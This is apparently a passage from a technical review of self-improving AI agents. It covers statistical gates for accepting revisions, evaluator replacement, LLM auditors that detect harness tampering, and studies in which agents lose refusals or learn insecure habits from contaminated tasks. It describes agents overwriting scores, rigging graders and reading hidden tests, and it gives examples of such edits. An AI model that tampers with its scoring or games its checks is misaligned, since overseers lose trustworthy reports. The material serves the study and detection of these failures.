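Under Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the null hypothesis is true. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. The average final wealth still cannot exceed the starting wealth of 1, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable. If the bettor reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would push the average above 1. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the tester checks after every task.

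| Only the old version solved | Only the new version solved | Wealth after 20 such tasks | Alarm at 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 12 | No |
| 16 | 4 | 28 | Yes |
| 17 | 3 | 66 | Yes |

The order of the results does not affect the final wealth, but it can affect whether there is an alarm, because an alarm stands even if the wealth later falls. Nine tasks in a row that only the old version solves are enough to raise an alarm, since 1.4⁹ is about 20.7. The "no alarm" in the first row therefore assumes that the wealth did not reach 20 earlier.

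A test that can be stopped at any time is somewhat less sensitive than one with a fixed sample size. In a test planned for exactly 20 such tasks, a split of 15 to 5 or worse would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so the tester would reject the revision.

The size of the stake also affects how quickly the wealth grows. A 40% stake is ideal if the old version wins 70% of the tasks on which the two differ, and the wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 36 of them. If the old version wins only 60%, the wealth does not tend to grow at this stake, and an alarm depends on luck. A 20% stake would work, but the wealth would typically take about 150 differing tasks to reach 20. The bettor may change the stake as results come in, provided each bet is fixed before its result is known.

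### Dividing the permitted error

E-values allow repeated checks on one revision, but testing 100 harmless revisions at 5% each could still cause about five false alarms. To limit the risk for the whole lineage, the owner divides a total error budget among the revisions. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. With 50 planned revisions, each could get 0.1%, so an alarm would require an e-value of at least 1,000.

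A loop with no planned end needs shares that keep shrinking but never add up to more than the budget. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the k-th test this share of a total budget δ₀:

δₖ = δ₀ / (Z × k × ln²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

The constant Z makes the shares add up to exactly δ₀. Sengupta points out that the seemingly obvious choice, 2, would make them add up to about 1.69δ₀.

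The table below compares the two methods with a 5% budget and the bet described above. The last column assumes that the old version wins 70% of the differing tasks.

| Test | Share of error | Wealth needed for an alarm | Typical number of differing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 50, equal shares | 0.1% | 1,000 | 84 |
| 1st, shrinking shares | 3.1% | 33 | 42 |
| 2nd | 0.61% | 164 | 62 |
| 10th | 0.026% | 3,900 | 100 |
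| 50th | 0.0019% | 52,000 | 132 |

The threshold for the fiftieth test is about 1,600 times the threshold for the first, but the number of tasks needed only triples because the wealth grows by multiplication. Dividing the error is therefore practical, but detecting small losses takes far more tasks.

### An agent that issues certificates

Sengupta's paper presents SEA, a self-modifying agent with four layers:

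1. A frozen language model.
2. A small "steering adapter", which sets how often the agent uses each of several short strategy instructions.
3. The scaffold, including the prompt, tools, memory and step limits.
4. Controllers outside the running agent, which decide whether to accept changes to the adapter and scaffold.

In each round, a controller writes a certificate, a structured record of its decision, the error it has spent and the measurements behind the decision. Not every certificate carries a statistical guarantee:

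| What the controller does | What its certificate contains | What the guarantee would require |
|---|---|---|
| Protects old abilities when the adapter changes | An upper bound on the loss on a few past tasks | The bound still holds when the agent influences its own tasks |
| Guards a learned model of preferences | An e-value for drift from a fixed reference | A reference based on real preferences |
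| Learns which strategy instructions work | The size of updates and the number of restarts | No error guarantee |
| Edits the scaffold | A lower bound on the gain over the previous version | A known limit on how far an edit changes the conditions of the test |
| Stores useful sequences of tool calls | A bound on the complexity of programs for new tasks | New tasks that resemble the old ones |

The e-value in the second row works like the bettor above. A change passes unless there is strong evidence against it, so the error limit controls false alarms. The scaffold gate instead passes an edit only if there is strong evidence that the edit does little or no harm, so its error limit controls how often bad revisions pass.

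To test an edit, the gate runs the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It computes a lower bound L on the average gain in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a confidence sequence, which is an error margin that stays valid at every sample size. It accepts the edit if:

L − ε × W ≥ −0.02

W measures how far the edit shifted the distribution of rewards, and ε is an assumed sensitivity, set to 0.1. This correction accounts for the possibility that a deployed edit changes the situations in which the agent is later tested.

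Such a gate is very hard to pass. With the published formula and settings, and ignoring the correction, the error margin for the first edit is about 0.48 after 52 paired tasks. The edit would have to raise the average reward by about 0.46, almost half the scale. An edit that left performance unchanged would need about 30,000 tasks to pass. The margin is this wide partly because it allows for the greatest possible variation between paired results, when in practice most pairs agree. The bettor's method avoids some of this waste because tied tasks leave the wealth unchanged.

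Sengupta does not claim to have proved that the gates are safe. The individual statistical results are established, but many of them assume tasks and evaluators that do not depend on the agent, and SEA influences both. Whether the guarantees still hold under that influence is an open conjecture. There is also no way to guarantee an estimate of ε made during a run.

#### What happened in the experiments

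SEA attempted 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with one run of each configuration. For each of the five models, the full suite solved one to six more tasks than the comparison run. For GPT-5.5, the score rose from 28 to 34. A control with the same surrounding code but every algorithm switched off solved 29, so Sengupta attributes five of the six extra tasks to the algorithms. A similar control for GLM 5.2 gave a gain of four.

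These gains are hard to separate from chance. With only the scaffold gate switched on, GPT-5.5 solved 36 tasks, the highest score, but the gate had accepted no edits. Sengupta concludes from the event log that this was effectively another run of the control, which had solved 29, and that the higher score was luck. If so, luck alone can change the score by seven tasks, more than the gain credited to the full suite. Extra attempts may also have helped, because the design can keep a good solution produced by a rejected scaffold.

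The full suite did not include the scaffold gate, because each scheduled round of the gate took about 90 minutes, while the other controllers took about 7 combined. The suite could still change the scaffold by storing tool sequences or adopting repairs, but it judged these changes by measured thresholds without an error budget. Such simple checks can be useful. In a test on recorded failures, a seemingly obvious repair for badly formatted edits fixed none of 34 cases, so the system rejected it.

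Other parts of the design remain untested. Nobody trained the adapter's weights, some controllers ran only in offline simulations, and no configuration ran twice. The experiments therefore include no scaffold edit that received an anytime-valid certificate. The event log did prove useful, because without it the score of 36 would have looked like a result of the gate.

### Losses that add up

Even if the certificate for every revision is correct, the score can keep falling across the lineage, because the losses that a gate permits between parent and child add up. SEA's scaffold gate allows a loss of two points per edit, so fifty accepted edits could in principle lose all 100 points.

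Making the allowance zero does not solve the problem, because small losses are hard to detect. Suppose that on 5.5% of tasks only the old version succeeds, and on 4.5% only the new version does. Even with the best stake, the bettor would typically need about 6,000 tasks to detect this one-point loss. After twenty such revisions, the total loss is 20 points. If on 25% of tasks only the anchor version now succeeds, and on 5% only the latest version does, comparing these two versions directly typically takes about 40 tasks to detect the loss.

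The owner therefore has to compare later versions with the anchor as well as with their parents, and allocate part of the error budget to each comparison.

The owner may be willing to accept some loss against the anchor, for example in exchange for lower costs. To test whether the loss exceeds an allowance τ, the bettor multiplies the wealth after each task by:

1 + λ(D − τ)

D is 1 if only the anchor solves the task, −1 if only the new version does, and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4 and τ = 0, this gives the multipliers 1.4 and 0.6 used above. With an allowance of three points (τ = 0.03), a tied task reduces the wealth slightly, because a tie is evidence that the versions are close. The allowance makes the test much slower. If the anchor alone solves 10% of tasks and the new version alone solves 5%, detecting a loss typically takes about 350 tasks without the allowance and about 2,200 with it,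 using the best stake in each case.

A single bet can run through the whole lineage, with each new version taking over from the last. This is valid for testing the claim that no version has been worse than the anchor, and it needs only one 5% budget. But the bet loses nearly all its wealth over a long period without any decline. After 100 differing tasks split evenly, the wealth under the original bet is about 0.00016, and gains from a later decline must first make up that loss. Starting a new bet for each version avoids this but requires dividing the budget.

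SEA compares new adapters with past results, but its experiments show how weak such a comparison can be. The controller stores up to four past tasks and the best reward on each. With so few tasks, the statistical margin in the first round is at least 0.68, far above the default limit of 0.1 on the certified loss. Sengupta raised the limit to 1.1 for the live runs so that the gate would not block every change. The average loss cannot exceed 1, so a certificate under this limit rules out nothing, although the gate can still reject a change with a large observed loss.

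### When the evaluator changes too

All these comparisons assume a fixed way of scoring. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its system, the RQGM, improves agents together with their evaluators, such as a paper writer with a paper reviewer. It is meant for tasks with no direct benchmark, and for searches in which the agents have learned everything a fixed evaluator can reward.

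The RQGM divides a search into phases:

1. It freezes one evaluator, which scores every agent during the phase.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces challengers to that evaluator and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper.
3. At a checkpoint, a challenger replaces the evaluator only if it has a higher cautious score on those examples.
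4. After a replacement, the search discards every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps scores from other sources, such as software tests, and rescores old agents when it returns to them.

The cautious score is the 5th percentile of the estimated accuracy. An evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples scores about 0.53, while one that is right on 70 of 100 scores about 0.62. The second scores higher despite its lower raw accuracy because it was tested on more examples.

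The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. For one evaluator, this limits total rescoring to about twice the evaluation budget, whereas rescoring everything after each evaluation would make the work grow with the square of the budget.

Freezing the evaluator makes the scores within a phase comparable, but unlike an error budget, it does not limit the error over a whole search. Iacob and colleagues show that if each of L selections has at most a 5% chance of falling below its cautious score, all the scores hold with probability at least 1 − 0.05L. For 11 selections, that lower bound is only 45%. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also makes the 5% condition harder to meet.

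#### What the changing evaluator achieved

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the RQGM's best coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the best coder from a search with fixed evaluation passed 21 (75.0%). Both used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. Even if the RQGM's coder passed every task the other passed, a bettor using the multipliers above would end with a wealth of only 1.96. On Polyglot, the rates were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks in 166, though the RQGM used less computation to find its coder.

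The evidence is stronger for paper writing, where a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the RQGM's best writer and 21.8% from the writer that the fixed-evaluator search produced. One of the four reviewers came from the RQGM itself, but the other three also favoured its writer. In proof writing, the RQGM's best agent scored 4.33 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. Without the RQGM's own grader on the panel, its agent scored 4.03 and the hand-built system scored 4.08.

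Ablation experiments support replacing evaluators and discarding old scores. With a fixed reviewer, the search ended with a writer whose 75 validation papers were all accepted, so the reviewer could no longer tell good writers from better ones. When the search replaced reviewers but kept the old reviewers' scores, the ranking of agents barely changed, and the search eventually stopped replacing reviewers.

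#### What the owner can no longer compare

Scores from different phases are not directly comparable. During the DeepSWE search, the final code reviewer and its predecessors judged 337 of the same patches. Of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, the earlier reviewers accepted 89% and the final reviewer accepted 47%. A coder's review score could therefore have fallen by almost half at a checkpoint even if the coder had not changed. The final reviewer was still more informative, because it accepted only 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewers.

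For the paper writer and the prover, which have no benchmark of their own, Iacob and colleagues name a best agent only within each phase, then use a fixed panel of judges to compare agents from different phases. An owner looking for slow drift likewise needs a fixed evaluator that scores the anchor version and the latest version together. When an evaluator is replaced at a checkpoint, any bet based on it has to end there, and any new bet needs its own share of the error budget.

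The RQGM's rules allow an owner to keep outputs and audit logs after the search discards the scores. An owner who also keeps a working copy of each old evaluator can rescore the saved outputs, as with the DGM's logs, and check whether a drop appears under both the old and the new evaluator.

The fixed examples give the evaluators a common scale, but the RQGM sometimes adds another goal. In paper reviewing, it collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer that won under this rule agreed with 80% of human decisions on held-out papers, compared with 84% for the best reviewer before the change. Iacob and colleagues wanted reviewers to be stricter with AI-written papers because another automated reviewer had accepted them up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. However, the collection changes each time a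 reviewer is replaced, so the reviewers' selection scores are no longer directly comparable either.

In a blog post about the project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that fixed examples also limit the evaluators to what those examples can measure. They propose adding goals while keeping the examples as a safeguard. The owner's record of evaluator versions would then have to include each change of goal.

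## Language models as auditors of scaffold edits

Every comparison of scores assumes the scores are genuine. If a revision alters the code that computes or saves them, the new version can beat both its parent and the anchor without being any better. The alteration would be visible in the diff, but people read diffs slowly, and the published HyperAgents runs alone contain about 450 iterations. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang and colleagues measured how well language models can check diffs for such alterations, then used one of the models to produce the tampering rates given earlier for the DGM and HyperAgents.

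### Five roles and seven obligations

In the study's opening example, most of a revision is harmless, but two changed lines replace the computed accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. Any later step that reads the saved file will treat the version as perfectly accurate.

Wang and colleagues give each case of tampering two labels. The first is the role of the code that fails:

| Role | What the code does |
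|---|---|
| Execution | Loads, configures or runs a version |
| Evaluation | Turns a version's output into scores or judgements |
| Selection | Decides which versions to keep |
| Recording | Saves versions, results and decisions |
| Propagation | Passes versions, records or memory on to later iterations |

The second label is the obligation that the edit breaks. The last column below illustrates each one for a coding agent:

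| Obligation | What must hold | An edit that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | Count a task as solved if the agent claims to have solved it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the value or event it stands for | Save 1.0 as the accuracy, whatever the result |
| Procedural integrity | A step follows the procedure laid down for it | Rerun failed tasks when the rules allow one attempt |
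| Authorisation and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Read the hidden tests during a task |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their contents | Change the reference answers |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item is linked to the right version, run and source | Save the parent's score under the child's number |
| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | Leave tasks that timed out out of the average |

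Overwriting the accuracy is a failure in the recording role, and it violates the obligation of representational fidelity. If the edit had instead made the grader accept every answer, the role would be evaluation and the obligation probably measurement validity. The categories can overlap. For example, omitting the tasks that timed out makes the set incomplete and may also break the procedure for computing the average.

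An auditor is supposed to assign both labels by comparing the code before and after the edit, regardless of the agent's intent or whether the edit raised the score. An agent that deletes log markers to defeat a check gets the same label as one that loses them in a careless rewrite. This suits an owner who needs a sound record whatever the reason for the damage, but the number of findings doesn't show how often agents tried to cheat.

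### Planting matched edits in real diffs

To measure an auditor's accuracy, a tester needs diffs with known answers. Real diffs come without them, and short invented examples would be too easy because the auditor would have little code to search. Wang and colleagues therefore planted edits in real diffs, much as mutation testing plants faults in a program:

1. They took recorded diffs from HyperAgents, the DGM and AFlow, a workflow optimiser described below, together with the earlier version of every file that each diff changed.
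2. They gave a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, examples of tampering that people had found in real runs.
3. The model wrote one to five pairs of edits for each diff. One edit in a pair breaks a chosen obligation. The other goes in the same place and has the same apparent purpose, but breaks none.

For the accuracy example, a pair could look like this:

| Version | Line inserted before the result is saved |
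|---|---|
| Tampered | `accuracy = 1.0` |
| Benign | `accuracy = round(accuracy, 3)` |

The benign twin touches a score and differs in style from the surrounding code as much as the planted edit does, so the auditor has to work out what the line does. Without the twin, an auditor could do well by flagging any line that touches a score. It could also look for code whose style differs from its surroundings, since one model wrote all the planted edits.

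The auditors had two tasks. In classification, they received the whole diff and the numbers of the lines to judge. In localization, they had to find the tampered lines themselves, which is closer to an owner's situation. The test sets contained 1,765 and 1,801 samples.

The labels depend on whether the generating model followed its instructions, and people checked only a subset. In a similar project, *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), software engineers reviewed examples that an automatic check had already selected and rejected about 19% of them. The engineers also judged realism, so the share with wrong labels was probably lower, but generated labels need checking.

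### How accurate the auditors were

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found in localization | Benign twins flagged in localization | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
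| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| fastText | 56.2% | 31.3% | 9.5% | not given |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | none |

Claude Opus 5 most accurately judged the lines the tester pointed out, and GPT 5.6 Sol found the most tampering on its own. Luna missed about a quarter of the planted cases but cost about 3% as much as Sol, or less than half a cent per sample. Sol had written the planted edits, which might have helped it and its two sister models. Opus 5 comes from another company and did about equally well, so this advantage was probably small.

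F1 alone gives a misleading picture of the fine-tuned Qwen model, a small one with nine billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised its classification F1 from 43.8% to 69.6%. F1 combines recall, the share of tampered edits that the auditor flags, with precision, the share of its flags that are correct, but it gives no direct credit for leaving benign edits unflagged. If 53.5% of the samples were tampered, a program that flagged every sample would have an accuracy of 53.5% and an F1 of 69.7%, almost exactly the model's results. Wang and colleagues suggest using the model for a first screening, but it flags 81.2% of benign twins, so it would save the next reader very little work.

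fastText, a simple classifier that relies on the words in a text, had an F1 of 39.7%, below the 51.0% for random guessing. The comparison makes it look worse than it was, because fastText seldom flagged anything and its accuracy was slightly better than chance. Still, if the tampered edits had contained many telltale words, it should have done much better. The matching therefore seems to have worked.

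Results vary more widely in other tests. Deshpande and colleagues built a set of 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained a reward hack, where the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 over the two classes of 45% when it judged each session alone, which is no better than guessing on such an even mix. This rose to 63% when the model could compare several sessions, and the proportion of benign sessions in the group also affected the results. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacks on programming problems.

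Newer models may explain part of the gap between 63% and 90%. The tasks also differ. Deshpande and colleagues' sessions average about 26 messages, and the model that generated them was told to make the hacks subtle. An owner should therefore test an auditor on planted edits in their own scaffold before relying on a published accuracy. Since comparison helps, it may also help to show the auditor several revisions of the same parent scaffold together, although neither study tried this on scaffold revisions.

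### Findings in published runs

Wang and colleagues chose Luna, for its low cost, to audit the published records of five systems. Two of these were the DGM and HyperAgents. The others were:

- **ADAS:** Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a "meta" agent write new agents in code, drawing on an archive of earlier ones.
- **AFlow:** Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, used a tree search to improve workflows, which are programs that combine several model calls.
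- **ScientistOne:** Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, built a research system that reads the literature, develops solutions in code and writes papers. It does not rewrite its own scaffold, but its agents edit task files and shared settings.

| System | Approximate iterations | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agents, on average |
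|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 130 | 84.6% | 1.12 | lineage not recorded |
| HyperAgents | 450 | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| DGM | 140 | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 55 | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 115 | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The iteration counts are calculated from the published totals and averages.

#### False alarms in large diffs

Luna flagged 6.3% of the benign twins. If it has the same chance of flagging each benign edit in a real diff, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n benign edits is:

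1 − 0.937ⁿ

For ten edits, this is 48%. An iteration counts as tampered if it has at least one finding, so a system that makes large revisions could have a high rate without any tampering. False alarms alone would produce AFlow's rate at about 3 benign edits per iteration, ScientistOne's at 5, the DGM's at 15, HyperAgents' at 20 and ADAS's at 29.

The real false-alarm rate may well be lower. The planted twins were in places where tampering was plausible, such as the code that saves a score, whereas many natural edits add a search tool or reword a prompt, which Luna would presumably flag less often. The test did not measure this, because it counted false alarms only on the planted twins, not in the rest of the diff. It also used no diffs from ADAS, which has the highest rate of all, or from ScientistOne, so Luna's accuracy on those two systems is unknown.

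A flag on a whole diff is weak evidence of tampering. Under the same assumptions, Luna would flag 86% of ten-edit diffs that contain one tampered edit and 48% of clean ones. About 64% of flagged diffs would contain a tampered edit if half of all diffs did, but only 17% would if one in ten did. A flag on a particular edit is much stronger evidence, because Luna was about twelve times as likely to flag a tampered edit as its benign twin. The flagged lines are therefore more useful to an owner than the percentage of flagged iterations.

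The findings in ADAS do not look like independent random errors. Such errors, averaging 1.12 per iteration, would leave about a third of the iterations without a finding, but only 15.4% had none. Luna probably kept flagging something that occurs in most ADAS agents. This could be a real violation or a normal feature of ADAS that Luna wrongly flagged each time. Reading a few dozen of the findings should be enough to tell which. Wang and colleagues inspected only a sample of Luna's findings across the systems by hand.

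The rates also leave out tampering that Luna missed. It missed about a quarter of the planted tampering, so an iteration without a finding may still contain tampering. Because Luna both raises false alarms and misses tampering, a figure such as 73.6% is best read as the share of iterations that deserve a closer look. The evidence that tampering does occur is firmer, because people found the examples that guided the planting by reading real runs.

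#### Differences between the systems

The same model audited all five systems, so the differences between them are easier to trust than any single rate. Chance cannot explain the gap between AFlow and ADAS, which each have more than 100 iterations. The 11-point gap between AFlow and ScientistOne is less certain because ScientistOne has only about 55 iterations. The gap between the DGM and HyperAgents is similar in size and based on more data, but iterations in one run share code, so they are not independent.

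Even a clear difference in the rates may not reflect a difference in the tendency to tamper. AFlow's low rate is consistent with its design, which leaves few places where an edit could interfere with the loop. Its search changes only the prompts, the code that connects the steps and the choice of ready-made operations. The model, temperature and output format are fixed, and the evaluator is supplied from outside.

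ADAS has the highest rate despite having limits of this kind. Its meta agent writes only a function that takes in a task and returns an answer, within a framework of under 100 lines, and the search scores the result on separate validation data. One possible reason for the high rate is that ADAS writes a new agent in each iteration, while AFlow modifies an existing workflow, so Luna may have had more new code to judge in ADAS. It would be fairer to compare findings per changed line than findings per iteration.

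Wang and colleagues also report that the findings are distributed differently in each system. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concern evaluation, and half of all findings are breaches of procedure. In the DGM, the largest role they single out is recording, at 30%. Execution accounts for about 42% of the findings in both ADAS and ScientistOne, and provenance accounts for 48% in AFlow.

These profiles need more caution than the rates. Luna gave the correct role for only 40.2% of the planted edits and the correct obligation for 46.0%. These figures count missed edits as wrong; among the edits it found, Luna got the role right about 54% of the time and the obligation about 61%. AFlow and ScientistOne have only 21 and 17 findings in total. The profiles support Wang and colleagues' advice not to build an audit around a single type of tampering, but they are too uncertain for an owner to use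 them to decide which types to ignore.

#### Evaluation findings in HyperAgents

The large share of evaluation findings in HyperAgents is puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed, partly to prevent gaming.

Luna may have misread some of the agents' ordinary work. In two of the domains, paper review and mathematics grading, the agents' task is to judge other people's work, so a change to an agent's own grading method could look like a change to its evaluator. The agents also write code to track and summarise their scores, and this code can be wrong without affecting the official result.

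The evaluator may also be less well protected than the paper implies. According to *Evolution loop*, a page in the HyperAgents code documentation, the scoring script runs in the same container as the agent's edited code, and the listed steps do not include restoring the script before evaluation. An owner can resolve this uncertainty by comparing the script's hash with that of a trusted copy before each evaluation, or by running the script in a separate container.

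Protecting the evaluator does not prevent all gaming. Zhang and colleagues keep the final test tasks away from the agents, but acknowledge that an agent can still game the training tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study of thousands of optimisation runs, checks for gaming without relying on reading code, by comparing the score available to the agent with its performance on held-out tasks. A saved accuracy of 1.0 would stand out in this comparison, but a result filed under the wrong version might not affect either score.

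### Findings that survive to the final agent

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of each run's best agent and counted the findings still present. In the DGM and HyperAgents, some findings introduced in the first ten iterations remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. AFlow's runs lasted at most about 20 iterations, and some of its final agents had no findings.

The design of these systems makes edits likely to survive for a long time. HyperAgents, for example, rebuilds each parent by applying all the patches from its ancestors in order, so an edit stays until a later patch reverses it. A harmless edit that Luna flagged by mistake would stay in the same way, so an edit's survival is not evidence that Luna's finding was correct.

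It also doesn't show that the search favours tampered versions. At HyperAgents' average rate, a line of five or six revisions would collect about 5.2 findings even if tampering had no effect on selection. At the DGM's rate, three revisions would be enough to collect 3.5. To find out whether tampering helps a version survive, one would have to compare findings per revision among the best agents' ancestors and in dead-end branches. If the rate were clearly higher among the ancestors, the loop would probably be rewarding tampering.

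ScientistOne has its own audit, which allows a partial cross-check. Before it picks its best solution, it uses language models to check for code that breaks the task's rules, for example by hard-coding known answers, and discards the flagged solutions. Luna still reported an average of one finding per final best version. ScientistOne's filter may have missed some violations, or Luna may have applied its wider definition to edits that break no task rule. Auditors with different definitions can disagree and both be right, so an owner has to write down what counts as tampering before the audit begins.

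### Adding an auditor to the loop

Suppose an owner audits 100 revisions of ten edits each, and ten of the 1,000 edits have been tampered with. At the measured rates, Luna would flag seven or eight of those ten, along with 62 benign edits. A person could read these roughly 70 edits instead of all 1,000, but most of them would be benign.

A second auditor could further reduce the number of false alarms. If Opus 5 judged only the flagged lines and was right about 90% of the tampered edits and 90% of the benign ones, about seven tampered and six benign edits would remain flagged. This assumes that the two models make independent mistakes. An edit that misleads one model may well mislead another, so more false alarms would probably remain in practice.

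The agent must also be unable to interfere with the audit. The auditor should receive the full diff from version control instead of the agent's summary. The owner should occasionally plant a few known cases of tampering and check that the auditor still finds them, particularly after its underlying model changes. However, this tests only for faults that somebody thought to plant. In another case, a panel of language models approved edits that made an agent's code less secure.

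## Unsafe habits acquired during self-improvement and kept afterwards

A revision can raise an agent's score without altering the scoring code or otherwise cheating and still make the agent less safe, because most scores do not measure safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls such unintended changes "misevolution" and measures them in several self-improving agents.

### Safety losses that nobody planted

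One experiment used AFlow, the workflow optimiser with the lowest rate of tampering findings in the audit described above. AFlow started with a one-step workflow that writes an answer and spent 20 iterations improving it on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The researchers then gave the first and best workflows the RedCode-Gen benchmark's 160 requests for malicious programs, such as viruses and ransomware. A safe agent should refuse all of them.

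Another experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that saves lessons from earlier tasks and adds them to its prompt. The agent collected lessons over three rounds on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then took the same safety test. Neither experiment changed the models' weights.

| | Workflow (AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B) | Memory (SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 81.6% → 93.3% | 46.0% → 60.0% |
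| Malicious requests refused | 36.3% → 5.6% | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Successful malicious requests | 54.4% → 83.1% | 0.6% → 20.6% |

AFlow's final workflow looks harmless. It writes three answers independently, and a last step selects one. Shao and colleagues describe a case where this step selected a more complete program over two that only imitated part of an attack.

If each of the three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the last step never picks a refusal when it has an alternative, the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do. That happens 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, close to the measured rate of 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because refusals depend heavily on the request and the attempts are therefore not really independent. Still, a revision could remove most refusals this way without containing any harmful instructions, and a reviewer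 reading the diff would see a standard method of improving accuracy.

The cause of SE-Agent's decline is less clear. Its prompt was one sentence long in the first test, but in the second it also contained the saved lessons and an invitation to learn from them. Adding unrelated text of the same length instead would have shown how much the lessons' content mattered. Refusal rates also vary with the setup. Before evolution, Qwen2.5-72B refused 36.3% of the requests in the AFlow experiment and 46.3% in a separate memory experiment, but a fall of 45 points is much larger than this 10-point difference.

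Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60, when it became much less safe. The regular tests narrowed the change down to the previous ten conversations, and the logs supplied a likely cause: the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

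#### Tools that agents write and reuse

Shao and colleagues also studied the helper tools that agents write for themselves. They prepared 25 pairs of tasks, each aimed at a known type of security flaw. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a reusable tool. The second was similar, but a careless tool could cause damage. In one pair, the agent had to check whether a web address belonged to a certain domain, and it wrote a tool that only tested whether the address ended with the domain's name. When the agent reused the tool in the second task, the tool accepted `malicious_example.com` as part of `example.com`.

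Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the second task of each pair. It rated 65.5% of runs unsafe on average across agents running on eight models, with a range of 56% to 76%. The tool was flawed in slightly more than half of the unsafe runs, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool unsafely. Human judges reviewed all cases for two of the models and mostly agreed with Gemini, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.82.

These rates do not show that the agents became less safe, because the researchers did not compare them with agents that solved the second task from scratch, which might have written equally careless code. The researchers also reported no task scores for this experiment, so the evidence that safety fell while performance rose comes from the workflow and memory experiments. Still, a mistake in a reused tool affects every later task that calls the tool.

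A tool can also become dangerous without changing. In another example, a user asked an agent for a tool that makes two folders identical, and the agent wrote one. Later, a different user wanted to replace one settings file on a live system. The agent chose the same tool, which would have deleted every other settings file in the folder. The tool's hash was unchanged, and it would still have passed any test written for its original purpose.

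### A habit learned from contaminated tasks

Roesner and Kohno investigated whether an outsider with no access to an agent's code or model could deliberately cause such a change by supplying the tasks on which the agent evaluates and improves itself.

The main experiment concerned programs that fetch web pages. These programs normally check a site's certificate to confirm that they have reached the real site. Code that skips this check works just as well on ordinary sites, but it lets someone between the program and the site read or alter the data.

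The DGM, SICA and HyperAgents improved themselves on either a clean or a contaminated version of a small benchmark. Roesner and Kohno then tested an agent from each run on ten new tasks, three times each. These tasks used ordinary sites with valid certificates, so the agent had no reason to skip the certificate check.

| System and model | Improvement tasks | Runs | Score on those tasks | Insecure code on new tasks |
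|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Clean | 2 | 100% in both | 0 of 30 in both |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | Contaminated | 2 | 100% in both | 30 of 30 in both |
| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Contaminated | 1 | 100% | 30 of 30 |
| HyperAgents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Clean | 2 | 100% in both | 0 of 30 in both |
| HyperAgents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Contaminated | 2 | 100% in both | 30 of 30 in both |
| DGM variant, Qwen3.5-397B | Clean | 2 | 100% in both | 0 of 30 in both |
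| DGM variant, Qwen3.5-397B | Contaminated | 2 | 100% in both | 30 of 30 in both |
| DGM variant, gpt-oss-120b | Contaminated | 2 | 40% and 60% | 0 of 30 in both |
| DGM variant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Contaminated | 2 | 20% and 40% | 0 of 30 in both |

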